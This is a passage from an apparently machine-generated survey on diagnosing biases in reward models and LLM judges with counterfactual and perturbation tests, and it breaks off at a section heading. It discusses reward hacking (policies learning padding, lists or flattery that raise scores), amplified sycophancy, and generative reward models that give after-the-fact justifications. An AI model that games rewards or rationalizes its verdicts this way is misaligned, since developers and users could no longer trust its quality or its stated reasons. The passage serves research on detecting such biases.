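# Counterfactual and perturbation methods for diagnosing reward model biases

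## Reward models, judges and the question a diagnostic asks

A reward model takes a prompt and a language model's response and returns a single number that grades the response. Developers use this score to decide which responses the language model should learn to produce, so the language model tends to learn whatever raises the score. A correct fact may raise it, but so may bullet points, flattery or length, and the score alone does not show which of these did. To find out, researchers use counterfactual and perturbation methods, in which they change one property of a response, keep the rest the same as far as they can, and record how the score changes.

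### Training on comparisons

Most people find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal answer, so reward models learn from comparisons. An annotator sees a prompt with two responses and picks one, which is labelled "chosen", while the other is labelled "rejected". Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from PRISM, a collection of human feedback on many language models. A user asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, then added that political positions change and that the user should check a recent source. The annotator preferred the second answer. The data record that choice but not the reason for it, which could have been the correct name, the fuller reply, the note of caution or some combination of these.

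To build the reward model, developers usually take a pretrained language model, remove the final layer, which predicts the next word, and put in its place a small layer that outputs one number. Training then adjusts the network until its scores reproduce the annotators' choices. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that an annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

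$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Suppose the two responses score 2.0 and 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and $\sigma(1.5)$ is about 0.82, so the model predicts that 82 annotators in 100 would pick the first response. Equal scores give 50 in 100, and a difference of 3 gives 95. The training loss for a pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's choice. Here the loss is about 0.20 if the annotator picked the first response and 1.70 if they picked the second. If they picked the second, training pushes the two scores toward each other and eventually past each other.

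The formula uses only the difference between the scores. Adding 100 to both doesn't change the prediction, so a score of 2.0 means nothing by itself, and a diagnostic has to compare scores for responses to the same prompt.

The scores also depend on more than the comparisons. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) reports the scores that ten open reward models gave to every possible one-token answer to value-laden questions, and finds large differences among models with similar training objectives. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the model built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", and the model built on Meta's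 Llama gave its highest to variants of "Freedom". No one could have predicted this difference by reading every comparison in the training data, so the reward model itself needs testing.

### Judges

A judge does a similar job to a reward model, but it is a general language model prompted to score a response or choose between two. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which gave the practice its name, lists two advantages: judges are cheap to run at scale, and they can explain their verdicts.

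*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) defines reward models and comparative judges as different functions. A reward model maps a prompt and one response to a real number, while a comparative judge maps a prompt and two responses to 1 if the first is better and 0 if not. Because a reward model processes each response separately, the order of the two cannot affect its scores. A comparative judge processes both together, so order can affect its verdict, and the 2023 paper found that most judges at the time tended to favor the first answer.

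Judges still need diagnostics even though they explain their verdicts, and their written reasons are better treated as one more output to test. One can check this on a hybrid type, the generative reward model. Developers train a language model on preference data, and it writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *RightDiff* that when training rewards only the correct verdict, such a model can pick up length or formatting as a cue and then generate plausible criteria that justify the result. The stated reasons may then be irrelevant to the verdict, even when the verdict is right.

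### How a score shapes a policy

The policy is the language model that writes the responses, and the base policy is that model before it is optimized against a score. Scores affect what users see in two main ways, and *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) describes both in the same notation.

The simpler way is best-of-N selection. For each prompt, the developer draws $N$ responses from the base policy, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score:

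$$y^* = \underset{y \in \{y_1,\dots,y_N\}}{\arg\max}\; r(x,y), \qquad y_1,\dots,y_N \sim \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x).$$

Only the choice among the policy's outputs changes, while the policy stays the same. Suppose the base policy produces a certain kind of high-scoring answer one time in ten. With four draws, the chance that at least one is of that kind is $1 - 0.9^4$, or about 34%, and an answer of that kind is selected whenever one appears.

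Reinforcement learning changes the policy. Training searches for the policy $\pi$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

In words, this is the average score of the policy's responses minus a penalty for moving away from the base policy. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures that distance: it is zero when the two policies give every response the same probability and grows as they come apart. Developers add the penalty because the reward model is imperfect, and a policy free to go anywhere could end up producing strange text that happens to score well. A larger $\beta$ weakens the penalty. (Many papers place the constant in front of the KL term instead, and there a larger value strengthens it.)

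In the ideal solution, each response's probability is its base probability times $e^{\beta r(x,y)}$, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. If the earlier one-in-ten answer scores one point above every alternative and $\beta = 2$, its odds rise from 1:9 to about 7.4:9, and its share of responses rises from 10% to 45%.

Either formula uses only a response's score and how often the base policy produces that response. The policy will therefore produce more of whatever earned the extra point, whether that was a correct fact or a numbered list. How many more lists it writes depends on the joint distribution of lists and scores in the base policy's responses.

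### Reward hacking

Reward hacking occurs when optimization raises the score but lowers the quality it was meant to measure. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe it as a gap between a true objective, which nobody can observe directly, and a proxy that developers can compute. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being reliable once people make it a target. Early in training, score and quality tend to rise together. Later, the policy moves toward kinds of response that the reward model's training data barely covered, where the score can depend mostly on surface traits. Replacing the human annotators still leaves a gap, because a judge's own blind spots carry over into the reward, and an automatic checker such as a unit test covers the final answer but not the reasoning behind it.

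*Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an unusually clear case from production. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models had begun to put goblins and gremlins into their metaphors, and the company traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality that ChatGPT users could select. That personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. When OpenAI compared outputs for the same task, those containing "goblin" or "gremlin" tended to get the higher Nerdy score in 76.2% of the datasets it audited. The habit also spread to responses produced without the Nerdy prompt. The comparison was enough to identify the reward responsible, but the outputs could differ in more than those two words. An answer that mentions a goblin is probably more playful throughout, and the reward was meant to encourage playfulness, so the comparison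 cannot show how much of the higher score was due to the word.

### Spurious correlation

That difficulty originates in the comparisons that reward models learn from. A spurious correlation here is a link between a property of responses and the annotators' choices that holds in the data even though the annotators weren't choosing for that property. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) defines this in terms of features, which are numbers computed from a response, such as its token count. Preferences depend only on the core features, but spurious features can still help predict them. In the paper's simplified mathematical model of preference training, training can pick up a spurious feature in two ways. Chosen responses may have more of the feature on average, or the feature may vary together with a core feature and therefore help predict preferences, as length would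 if careful answers were also longer. Both depend only on the distribution that the comparisons come from, so collecting more comparisons of the same kind does not prevent either.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), reviewing earlier work, notes that longer responses are over-represented among the chosen responses in preference data. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons from a widely used training set, Bharadwaj and colleagues found that when only one response had list-like structure, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. For technical jargon the figure was 54.4%. Neither figure proves that the annotators were wrong, since lists often make an answer clearer, but training on such data encourages a reward model to reward lists whether or not they help.

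### What benchmark accuracy leaves out

The usual way to check a reward model is to count how often it ranks two responses correctly. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first widely used benchmark of this kind. It has 2,985 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected response, covering chat, deliberately tricky chat, safety and reasoning. Some pairs compare correct code with buggy code, and others compare a refusal with a harmful answer. The reward model scores each response separately. Its accuracy is the percentage of pairs in which it scores the chosen response higher, so random guessing gives 50%.

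Two invented scorers illustrate what that percentage does not measure. Scorer A gives 1 point to a correct answer and 0 to a wrong one. Scorer B gives each answer a score equal to its word count divided by 100. The test has three pairs of answers, and the correct answer happens to be the longer one in each pair.

| Pair | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Scorer A | Scorer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
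| 1 | 180 words | 60 words | 1 against 0 | 1.8 against 0.6 |
| 2 | 240 words | 150 words | 1 against 0 | 2.4 against 1.5 |
| 3 | 120 words | 90 words | 1 against 0 | 1.2 against 0.9 |

Both scorers have an accuracy of 100%. If the wrong answer in the third pair is padded to 200 words with text that adds nothing of substance, Scorer A still gives it 0, but Scorer B gives it 2.0, well above the correct answer. A policy optimized against Scorer B would therefore learn to pad its answers.

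Reward models with nearly the same average accuracy can have different style biases, as *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) shows. The paper objects that benchmark builders often take the better response from a strong language model and the worse one from a weak model, so a scorer can succeed by recognizing the strong model's style. Liu, Yao and colleagues instead had GPT-4o write most of the correct and incorrect responses, and produced each in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. Two of the models they tested, BTRM_Qwen2_7b and SOLAR-10.7B, had average accuracies of 64.9% and 64.8%. When the correct response had the more elaborate style, they scored 90.7% and 57.5%. When the wrong response had it, they scored 34.5% and 69.4%. The first model favors elaborate style so strongly that it does worse than chance when the wrong response is more elaborate,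 while the second slightly favors plainer responses.

The ranking of reward models can change between benchmarks. In a comparison by Chen and colleagues, SteerLM-RM-70B scores 88.8 on RewardBench and 52.5 on RM-Bench, while InternLM2-7B-Reward scores 87.6 and 67.1.

Harder tests help, but they still mostly count correct rankings. In most categories of *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a reward model must pick the one right response among four, which lowers the guessing rate to 25%. Models score about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out that accuracy depends only on which of two scores is higher, not on how far apart they are. They prove that even a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy extremely slowly if it gives the policy's likely responses nearly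 equal scores. Accuracy is therefore an incomplete guide to how well training will go, and it was not designed to identify which property of a response raised its score.

In one example, Liu and colleagues gave the reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B three one-sentence explanations of Schrödinger's cat. The correct one, that the cat illustrates quantum superposition, scored 4.48. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" made the explanation false, and it scored 4.47. A third version kept this error but added a closing remark about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics, and it scored 4.66. The closing remark changed the score by 0.19 points, compared with 0.01 for the factual error.

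This comparison is the right kind, but it uses a single prompt and the closing remark changes more than the length, so we shouldn't conclude much from it about the model in general. Researchers pick an attribute, which is a property they can describe in words, such as "contains a list" or "agrees with the user". They then try to estimate its attribute effect, the average change in score when that attribute changes and everything else stays fixed. They use quite different methods to produce the altered response, or to do without one, but they all ask how the score would change if only that attribute were different.

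## Behavioral tests of language systems before reward models

Researchers first developed these methods on classifiers, which assign a text one label from a short list. Like a reward model, a classifier can do well on a benchmark by relying on the wrong property of the text. Between 2018 and 2022, several groups developed ways to test for this by changing the model's input and recording its output, without access to its internals.

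### Labels that leaked into the wording

In natural language inference, a classifier receives a premise and a hypothesis and must decide whether the premise makes the hypothesis definitely true (entailment), definitely false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). To build the SNLI and MultiNLI datasets, crowd workers wrote one hypothesis of each kind for each premise. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. Without the premise, it should have done little better than always guessing the most common label, which gives 34.3% on SNLI. Its accuracy was 67.0% on SNLI and about 53% on MultiNLI.

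The workers' habits explain most of this. To write a contradiction quickly, they often added "nobody" or "no", or wrote that someone was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. For entailment, they replaced "dog" with "animal". For neutral hypotheses, they added a purpose or a reason, which made the sentences longer. The paper calls these patterns annotation artifacts and traces some of them to the instructions, whose example rewrote two dogs running through a field as "animals outdoors". The problem is that certain words correlate with certain labels across the dataset, even though the artifacts don't make any individual label wrong. Preference data has the same problem when longer responses are over-represented among the chosen ones.

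Artifacts also inflated the accuracy of models that did receive the premise. DIIN, a strong model at the time, had an accuracy of 93.4% on the SNLI test examples that the hypothesis-only classifier got right and 72.7% on the rest. Filtering the data can create new artifacts. For example, deleting every contradiction that contains "no" makes the word a sign of the other two labels. Replacing the crowd workers with language models does not help either, because the models' hypotheses also contain artifacts, according to *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024).

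Still, finding a pattern in the data does not prove that a given model uses it. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) tested classifiers for reliance on ten surface patterns that predict labels in MultiNLI. It used a language model to edit the patterns out of examples while preserving the relation between the sentences, then checked whether the classifier's probability for the associated label fell. BERT, a pretrained language model that researchers often fine-tune as a classifier, relied on nine of the ten patterns, and its successor RoBERTa relied on six. Neither relied on the pattern of "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, even though its presence made the odds of the associated label ten times as high.

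### CheckList

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, borrowed the idea of behavioral testing from software engineering and called their method CheckList. The tester lists capabilities that a task requires, such as handling negation, names or typos, and writes up to three types of test for each:

- A minimum functionality test is a set of very simple examples with known labels.
- An invariance test applies an edit that should leave the prediction unchanged.
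- A directional expectation test applies an edit that should move the prediction a certain way, or at least not the opposite way.

The table gives one sentiment analysis test of each type and the percentage of cases each system failed. The first three systems are commercial services.

| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality: "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" should not be negative | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
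| Invariance: swap one place name for another in a tweet to an airline | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| Directional: add "You are lame" to such a tweet, and sentiment should not become more positive | 0.8 | 34.6 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 13.2 |

Benchmark accuracy can hide weaknesses like BERT's in the first row. BERT's accuracy was 91.5% on standard test sentences that contain a negation, but those sentences usually contain other clues to the sentiment. The CheckList sentences give the classifier few clues besides the negation.

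The invariance and directional tests need no labels. A tester who swaps San Jose for Denver doesn't have to know whether the tweet is positive, only that the two predictions should match. This makes these tests the closest precursors of reward model diagnostics. They also helped Microsoft's team find many unknown bugs in a CheckList session of about five hours, even though the team had already tested its service on public and in-house benchmarks and through customer feedback.

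### Edits that change the right answer

A model can also fail by not reacting when the meaning changes. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova et al., 2020) tests for this by having researchers who know a dataset well make small edits to its test examples, usually ones that change the correct answer. In one dataset, the model must decide whether a caption is true of two photographs. A true caption says that two dogs are face to face in one image. Changing "two" to "three", or "dogs" to "cats", makes it false. The original and its edited versions form a contrast set. Because the edit is small, any artifact in the original probably survives it, so a model that relies on the artifact will give the same answer to both versions and get one wrong. The change from "superposition" to "entanglement" in the Schrödinger's cat example was an edit of this kind.

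Gardner and colleagues did this for ten datasets, and the model they tested on each one did worse on the edited examples. On movie reviews, BERT's accuracy fell from 93.8% to 84.2%. On the photograph captions, another model fell from 76.4% to 61.1%, and it got every example right in only 30.1% of the contrast sets. The edits might have made the examples harder, so the researchers also took some of the tests themselves, leaving out examples they had written. Their accuracy on movie reviews was nearly unchanged, at 94.3% on the original examples and 93.9% on the edited ones. On Quoref, a reading comprehension dataset, it fell from 95.2% to 88.4%, so added difficulty may account for part of the model's 15-point drop there.

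According to the paper, contrast sets have only "negative predictive power." Failing one exposes a fault in the model, but a model that passes may still have faults, since people can write only a few of the possible edits. The same limit applies to every reward model diagnostic that works by editing.

A year earlier, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, had paid crowd workers to make such edits in larger numbers. Workers had to reverse the sentiment of a movie review while keeping it coherent and making no unnecessary changes. A linear classifier based on word frequencies, trained on the original reviews, scored 80.0% on original test reviews and 51.0% on the edited ones, about the same as guessing. A small neural network fell from 79.3% to 55.7%, while BERT fell only from 87.4% to 82.2%. BERT's accuracy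 fell further on natural language inference, from 72.2% to 39.7% after workers rewrote the premises.

The linear classifier had learned to treat "horror" as a negative word and "romantic" as a positive one. Workers did not change these words when editing reviews, because a horror film can get a good review. Kaushik and colleagues therefore added the edited reviews to the training data, making it "counterfactually augmented." "Horror" then appeared about equally often under both labels and no longer helped predict them. The small neural network reached 92.0% accuracy on edited reviews when trained on the combined data, compared with 59.6% when trained on the same number of unedited reviews.

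The paper also defines spurious correlation causally, as a link between a property and a label that comes from confounding, such as a common cause, rather than from either affecting the other. In practice, one imagines changing the property and asks whether the correct label would change.

Two of the paper's checks suggest that "change only what is necessary" is a loose instruction. When two workers edited the same review, the positions they changed overlapped by only 25.5% on average. A BERT classifier also distinguished edited reviews from originals with 77.3% accuracy, against 50% for guessing, so the edits left traces besides the change of sentiment.

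Writing edits by hand was also slow, at roughly five minutes per review. Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2021), in *Polyjuice*, fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 to write them. The user can request a type of edit, such as a negation or a deletion, and mark where it should go. People then only label the results. Labeling an inference example took about 36 seconds, including quality checks, compared with about two minutes to write one by hand. The resulting contrast sets lowered accuracy about as much as the expert-written ones had. *Polyjuice* also re-examined the known link between negation words and predictions of contradiction. In hypotheses that an inference model had correctly classified as neutral, replacing a word such as "the" with "no" flipped the prediction to contradiction 92.8% of the time, while inserting "not" did so about 43% of the time. Some of those flips are correct, but Wu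 and colleagues found that many are not.

Automatic editing had its own drawbacks. Polyjuice could miss changes that depend on context, and in some contexts it produced negative words slightly more often than positive ones. A tester who doesn't notice such a tendency may attribute its effects to the classifier.

### Measuring the size of an effect

The tests so far count failures. To estimate how much an attribute matters, a diagnostic must also measure the size of its effect, which Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) set out to do in *CEBaB*. They had crowd workers rewrite 2,299 restaurant reviews to change one aspect of the visit (food, service, ambiance or noise) and keep the rest the same. This produced 15,089 texts, including the originals. Five people then rated each text from one to five stars. In the paper's toy example, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" gets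 four stars. With "terrible lobster" it gets two, so the effect of making the food bad is −2 for this pair.

The average effect of changing an aspect $C$ from value $c$ to $c'$ is

$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,\,x') \in D} \big[f(x') - f(x)\big],$$

where $D$ is the set of pairs that differ in that aspect, $x$ is the version with value $c$ and $x'$ the version with value $c'$. If $f$ is the rating that people gave, the formula yields the effect on human readers. If $f$ is the rating that a classifier predicts, it yields the effect on the classifier. For a change from negative to positive, in stars:

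| Aspect | Human raters | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

Abraham and colleagues consider the two columns well aligned, and the order is the same in both. But BERT gives service and ambiance noticeably more weight than people do. The human column averages over the whole dataset and BERT's may not, so the small gaps for food and noise are probably not meaningful. The 0.44-star gap for service looks more like a real difference.

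The paper also tested several methods that estimate these effects without human-written edits. Most did worse than a crude baseline that uses a different review with the desired combination of aspects instead of the edited one. This is a fairly strong reason to make the edit when possible.

### The same tests for a reward model

Each type of CheckList test has a version for reward models. For a minimum functionality test, the prompt could be "Which of these is not a mammal: a dog, a trout or a horse?" The response "A trout" should score higher than "A horse", and a template can produce hundreds of such questions. For an invariance test, the prompt could ask for two sentences about a delayed flight. The tester replaces Denver with San Jose in the response, and the score should stay about the same. For a directional test, the tester adds "You are lame" to the end of a correct and polite answer,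 and the score should not rise.

A minimum functionality test can check a classifier's predictions one at a time, because each input has a gold label, the answer that the dataset counts as correct. With a reward model, there is no correct score for a response such as "A trout", so the test can only compare its score with that of another response.

The pass criterion for CheckList's invariance test cannot be applied directly to reward models. CheckList counts a failure when the predicted label changes and its probability moves by more than 0.1, but a reward model predicts no label and its scores have no fixed scale. The Bradley-Terry formula can convert the score difference between the original and edited versions into a probability. A gap of about 0.41 points then means a 60% preference for one version, which is 0.1 away from even. This works only as well as the model's probabilities match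 real preferences, and the cutoff is still arbitrary. Another option is to check whether the edit changes which of two responses ranks higher. A later benchmark, reWordBench, tests reward models with meaning-preserving edits on a large scale.

CEBaB's formula for estimating the effect of an attribute applies to reward models almost unchanged, with the reward $r$ in place of $f$. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) defines a reward model's sensitivity in essentially this way. But there is no human rating on the reward scale to compare the estimate with. People and BERT rated restaurants on the same five-star scale, so one can say that BERT overrates service by 0.44, but nobody can say how many reward points a polite tone ought to be worth. Even with stars, no three of the five raters agreed on a rating for 12% of the texts.

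An edit that leaves a label unchanged may still change quality. CheckList uses typos as an invariance test because swapping two letters doesn't alter a tweet's sentiment. But typos make an answer slightly worse, so a reward model may be right to lower its score. Turning a paragraph into a list could help one reader and annoy another. The attribute can also be vague. Reber and colleagues point out that telling a language model to make a response "more helpful" produces different edits from telling it to make the response more helpful by adding relevant information, so the two instructions measure different attributes. Kaushik and colleagues' definition of "spurious" requires knowing whether the correct label would change, but for a reward model, people often disagree about what counts as better.

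Ravuru and Srivastava searched the preference data in RewardBench 2 for surface patterns, without testing any reward model. In the safety category, apologetic refusals predicted the preference label without exception, and they list this among the spurious correlations they found. But a refusal is often the better response to a harmful request, so the pattern may reflect what the benchmark was meant to reward.

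## What it means for an attribute to change a score

An attribute effect compares the score of a response with the score of a version that usually doesn't exist. Reber and colleagues define it in the notation of causal inference, which statisticians use for questions such as whether a drug works. Let $W$ equal 1 for a response that has the attribute and 0 for one that lacks it. For each prompt $X$, imagine two responses, $Y(1)$ with the attribute and $Y(0)$ without it, that are otherwise identical. If $R$ is the reward model's score, the average treatment effect (ATE) is

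$$\text{ATE} = \mathbb{E}\big[R(X,Y(1)) - R(X,Y(0))\big].$$

The attribute is the "treatment". A dataset normally contains a response either with the attribute or without it, but not both versions, just as we can't observe how a patient who took a drug would have done without it. Counterfactual methods try to supply the missing version.

The average can also cover only some of the responses. The average treatment effect on the treated (ATT) covers those that already have the attribute, and the average treatment effect on the untreated (ATU) covers those that lack it:

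$$\text{ATT} = \mathbb{E}\big[R(X,Y(1)) - R(X,Y(0)) \mid W=1\big], \qquad \text{ATU} = \mathbb{E}\big[R(X,Y(1)) - R(X,Y(0)) \mid W=0\big].$$

One estimates the ATT by removing the attribute from responses that have it, and the ATU by adding it to responses that lack it. The ATE is the average of the two, weighted by how common each kind of response is.

Suppose 30% of a policy's responses contain a list. Most of these give instructions, and the list raises their score by an average of 0.5 points. The other 70% are mostly conversation, where adding a list would lower the score by an average of 0.1 points. The ATT is then 0.5, the ATU is −0.1, and the ATE is $0.3 \times 0.5 - 0.7 \times 0.1 = 0.08$. The negative ATU means that adding lists to the other 70% would lower their average score, though a developer who looked only at the ATE might expect it to rise.

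A reward model scores each response separately, so the score difference within a true counterfactual pair is the same whether an editor adds the attribute or removes it. The ATT and ATU can therefore differ only because they average over different responses. Reber and colleagues expect them to differ partly because human preferences are often asymmetric, but that analogy doesn't quite fit.

Adding and removing an attribute often give different results. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to explain why a reward model scored one of two responses higher, then tested each explanation by adding the behavior it named to the lower-scoring response and removing that behavior from the higher-scoring one. With the best explainer for the reward model FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, adding the behavior raised the score in 65% of cases and removing it lowered the score in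 59%, but both edits worked in only 48%. In about 27% of cases, the behavior had the predicted effect on one response but not the other. Flawed edits probably account for some of these cases, but the same behavior may also matter more in one answer than in another.

### Why a difference in average scores can mislead

The difference in mean score between responses with and without the attribute is much easier to measure than a counterfactual effect. But it can be misleading because of confounding, which occurs when some other property tends to accompany the attribute.

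Suppose a reward model scores answers only on correctness, giving 2 points to a correct answer and 0 to a wrong one. In the test set, 70% of long answers and 40% of short answers are correct.

| Answers | Share correct | Mean score | Mean score after changing only the length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 70% | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Short | 40% | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Long answers score 0.6 points higher on average, so length appears to be worth 0.6. But changing an answer's length without changing its correctness leaves the score where it was, so the ATE, ATT and ATU of length are all zero. A little algebra shows where the 0.6 comes from:

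$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid W=1] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid W=0] = \text{ATT} + \Big(\mathbb{E}[R(X,Y(0)) \mid W=1] - \mathbb{E}[R(X,Y(0)) \mid W=0]\Big).$$

The term in large brackets is the gap that would remain between the two groups if no response had the attribute. Here it is 1.4 − 0.8 = 0.6, which is the entire difference. Scoring more answers would only make the estimate of 0.6 more precise.

Confounding can hide a real effect. Suppose a reward model gives 2 points to a correct answer and 0 to an incorrect one, then adds 0.5 points if the answer is long. If 40% of long answers and 65% of short ones are correct, both groups average 1.3 points, so comparing the averages would not reveal the effect of length.

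Reber and colleagues demonstrated the problem using HelpSteer, a dataset of responses that people rated on attributes including helpfulness and complexity. They drew a series of samples in which the share of complex responses that were also helpful rose from 50% to 100%. The apparent effect of helpfulness on the reward model ArmoRM's scores, measured as a difference in means, grew with that share even though the model stayed the same. Estimates from rewritten responses remained nearly constant.

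The two calculations also give different results on datasets that nobody has manipulated. Across the reward models that Reber and colleagues tested, the difference in means gave much larger effects for length, complexity and helpfulness than their rewriting method did, and smaller ones for sentiment. They suggest that much of the reported "length bias" may be an artifact of using the difference in means. The company NCSOFT built one of these models to correct several biases in FsfairX, including its preference for length. By the rewriting estimate, the correction was less effective than it seemed, and the new model may penalize complexity.

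One partial remedy is to compare responses to the same prompt, so that easy prompts don't make an attribute look good. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) describes this comparison but doesn't use it, because responses with a given attribute can be too rare to sample. Triple spaces between words, for example, appeared in 0.0% of the sampled responses. Comparing responses to the same prompt also wouldn't remove the confounding in the table if long answers to a given prompt are more often correct. Regression can adjust for correctness, but only if someone has measured it.

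The 0.6 is still useful for some purposes. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2024), a study of how texts affect readers, distinguishes two quantities. The natural causal effect is the combined effect of an attribute and whatever usually comes with it. The isolated causal effect is the effect of the attribute when the rest of the text has the same distribution in texts with and without it. In the example, the natural effect of length is 0.6 and its isolated effect is zero. Suppose the policy writes equal numbers of long and short answers, and a developer draws enough of them for each prompt that at least one is almost always correct. About 64% of the answers this reward model selects will be long (70 out of every 110 correct ones), although it gives no points for length. The isolated effect explains the scores, but the developer could not predict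 this shift from it alone.

### Attributes that name many edits

The definition assumes that "the same response with the attribute" describes one particular text. This is nearly true for an attribute such as ending with "Hope this helps!", but many different texts could fit the earlier example of "more helpful". If a user asks how long to boil an egg and the response is "Ten minutes", a more helpful response could add the time for a soft yolk, explain how to keep the shell from cracking, or ask which kind of egg the user wants. A reward model may score these three quite differently.

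Epidemiologists have argued about the same difficulty. *Methods in causal inference. Part 2* gives "weight loss" as an example of a vague treatment, because people lose weight through exercise, diet, depression, cancer or amputation. Causal inference normally requires consistency, which means that a treatment has a single well-defined meaning. *Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes* explains that without consistency, an analysis compares different treatments under the same label. Hernán and Taubman argued on these grounds that the effect of obesity on mortality is ill-defined until someone specifies how body weight changes. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* objects that, under this argument, researchers could no longer study states such as obesity or high blood pressure as causes.

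Pearl (2018) replies in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* that an effect need not depend on the method of intervention. One can define the effect of a state by the smallest hypothetical change that brings that state about. People talk sensibly about how tire pressure affects a ride without specifying whether heat or added air raised the pressure.

This reply solves only part of the problem for reward models. A reward model receives only the finished text, so it makes no difference who edited the text or how. But an answer can be made more helpful in many ways, and no single one is the smallest edit. Pearl accepts that a partly specified action, such as painting a wall "red or blue", has a range of effects rather than one, unless one adds further assumptions. "Make it more helpful" is also partly specified. The measured effect is therefore an average over the edits that the rewriter, the language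 model that makes the edit, tends to make. Anyone reporting such an effect should also report the rewriting instruction.

Some responses have no sensible counterpart with the attribute changed. Reber and colleagues asked a rewriter to change the sentiment of a neutral question about whether a user wanted clothes folded to the same size or perfectly square. After two rewrites, the question contained "annoyingly the same size" and "frustratingly square". Any resulting score change reflects the odd wording at least as much as the sentiment.

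### Length and content

Length can be measured precisely by counting tokens, but it is hard to change while holding everything else fixed. *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2025) describes length and content as entangled in natural text, so that changing one usually shifts the other. Lin and colleagues' framework makes this problem precise with a condition they call overlap, which requires that the attribute be able to take either value whatever the rest of the text is. Length fails this condition if "the rest" includes every word of a response, because the words determine the length.

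Researchers therefore have to use a looser meaning of "fixed". Kim and colleagues treat content as fixed if two responses convey the same meaning, even if their tone, redundancy or structure differs. They lengthen responses by, for example, inserting filler, using more words than necessary and repeating sentences, so they mostly measure the effect of redundancy, which is narrower than the effect of length.

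There are many ways to lengthen a response. One example in *RewardExplainer* starts from a six-word answer, "You can expect around 70% accuracy", and different edits lengthen it by repeating the point, restating the user's figures, mentioning related metrics or adding a confidence range. Even the edit that repeats the point changes more than the length, because it also replaces "around" with "approximately", as the paper's separate example of polished style does.

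Different ways of lengthening an answer can move its score in opposite directions. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 compare variants of its own answers with the ordinary version, so a win rate of 50% meant no preference. The win rate fell below 50% when the whole answer was copied three times, and well below 50% when the answer was filled with broad, unrelated details. Asking for a detailed answer raised it above 50%, while asking for a concise one lowered it. They conclude that length affects the judge mainly through the amount of information in the answer.

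Most of these variants were new answers written to a different instruction, not minimal edits, so the detailed answers may also have been better in other ways. Copying is a cleaner test because it adds no information. Together, the results suggest that the effect of length on this judge depends on what the added text contains, and that researchers should report whether they added repetition, padding or detail.

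Definitions of the ideal counterfactual also differ on whether changing one attribute may change others. Reber and colleagues require the two responses to be identical in all other respects, while *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) allows the changed attribute to affect other features and holds only the remaining factors constant. If an editor adds a worked example to an explanation, the stricter definition requires cutting something else to keep the length the same, whereas the looser one counts the extra length as part of the effect. The stricter definition is better for finding out why the score changed, but the looser one is closer to what a policy would do if it learned to add worked examples. Neither kind of pair is easy to produce. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* describes ideal textual counterfactuals as intractable to generate and uses language models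 to approximate them.

### Effects that exist only for some prompts

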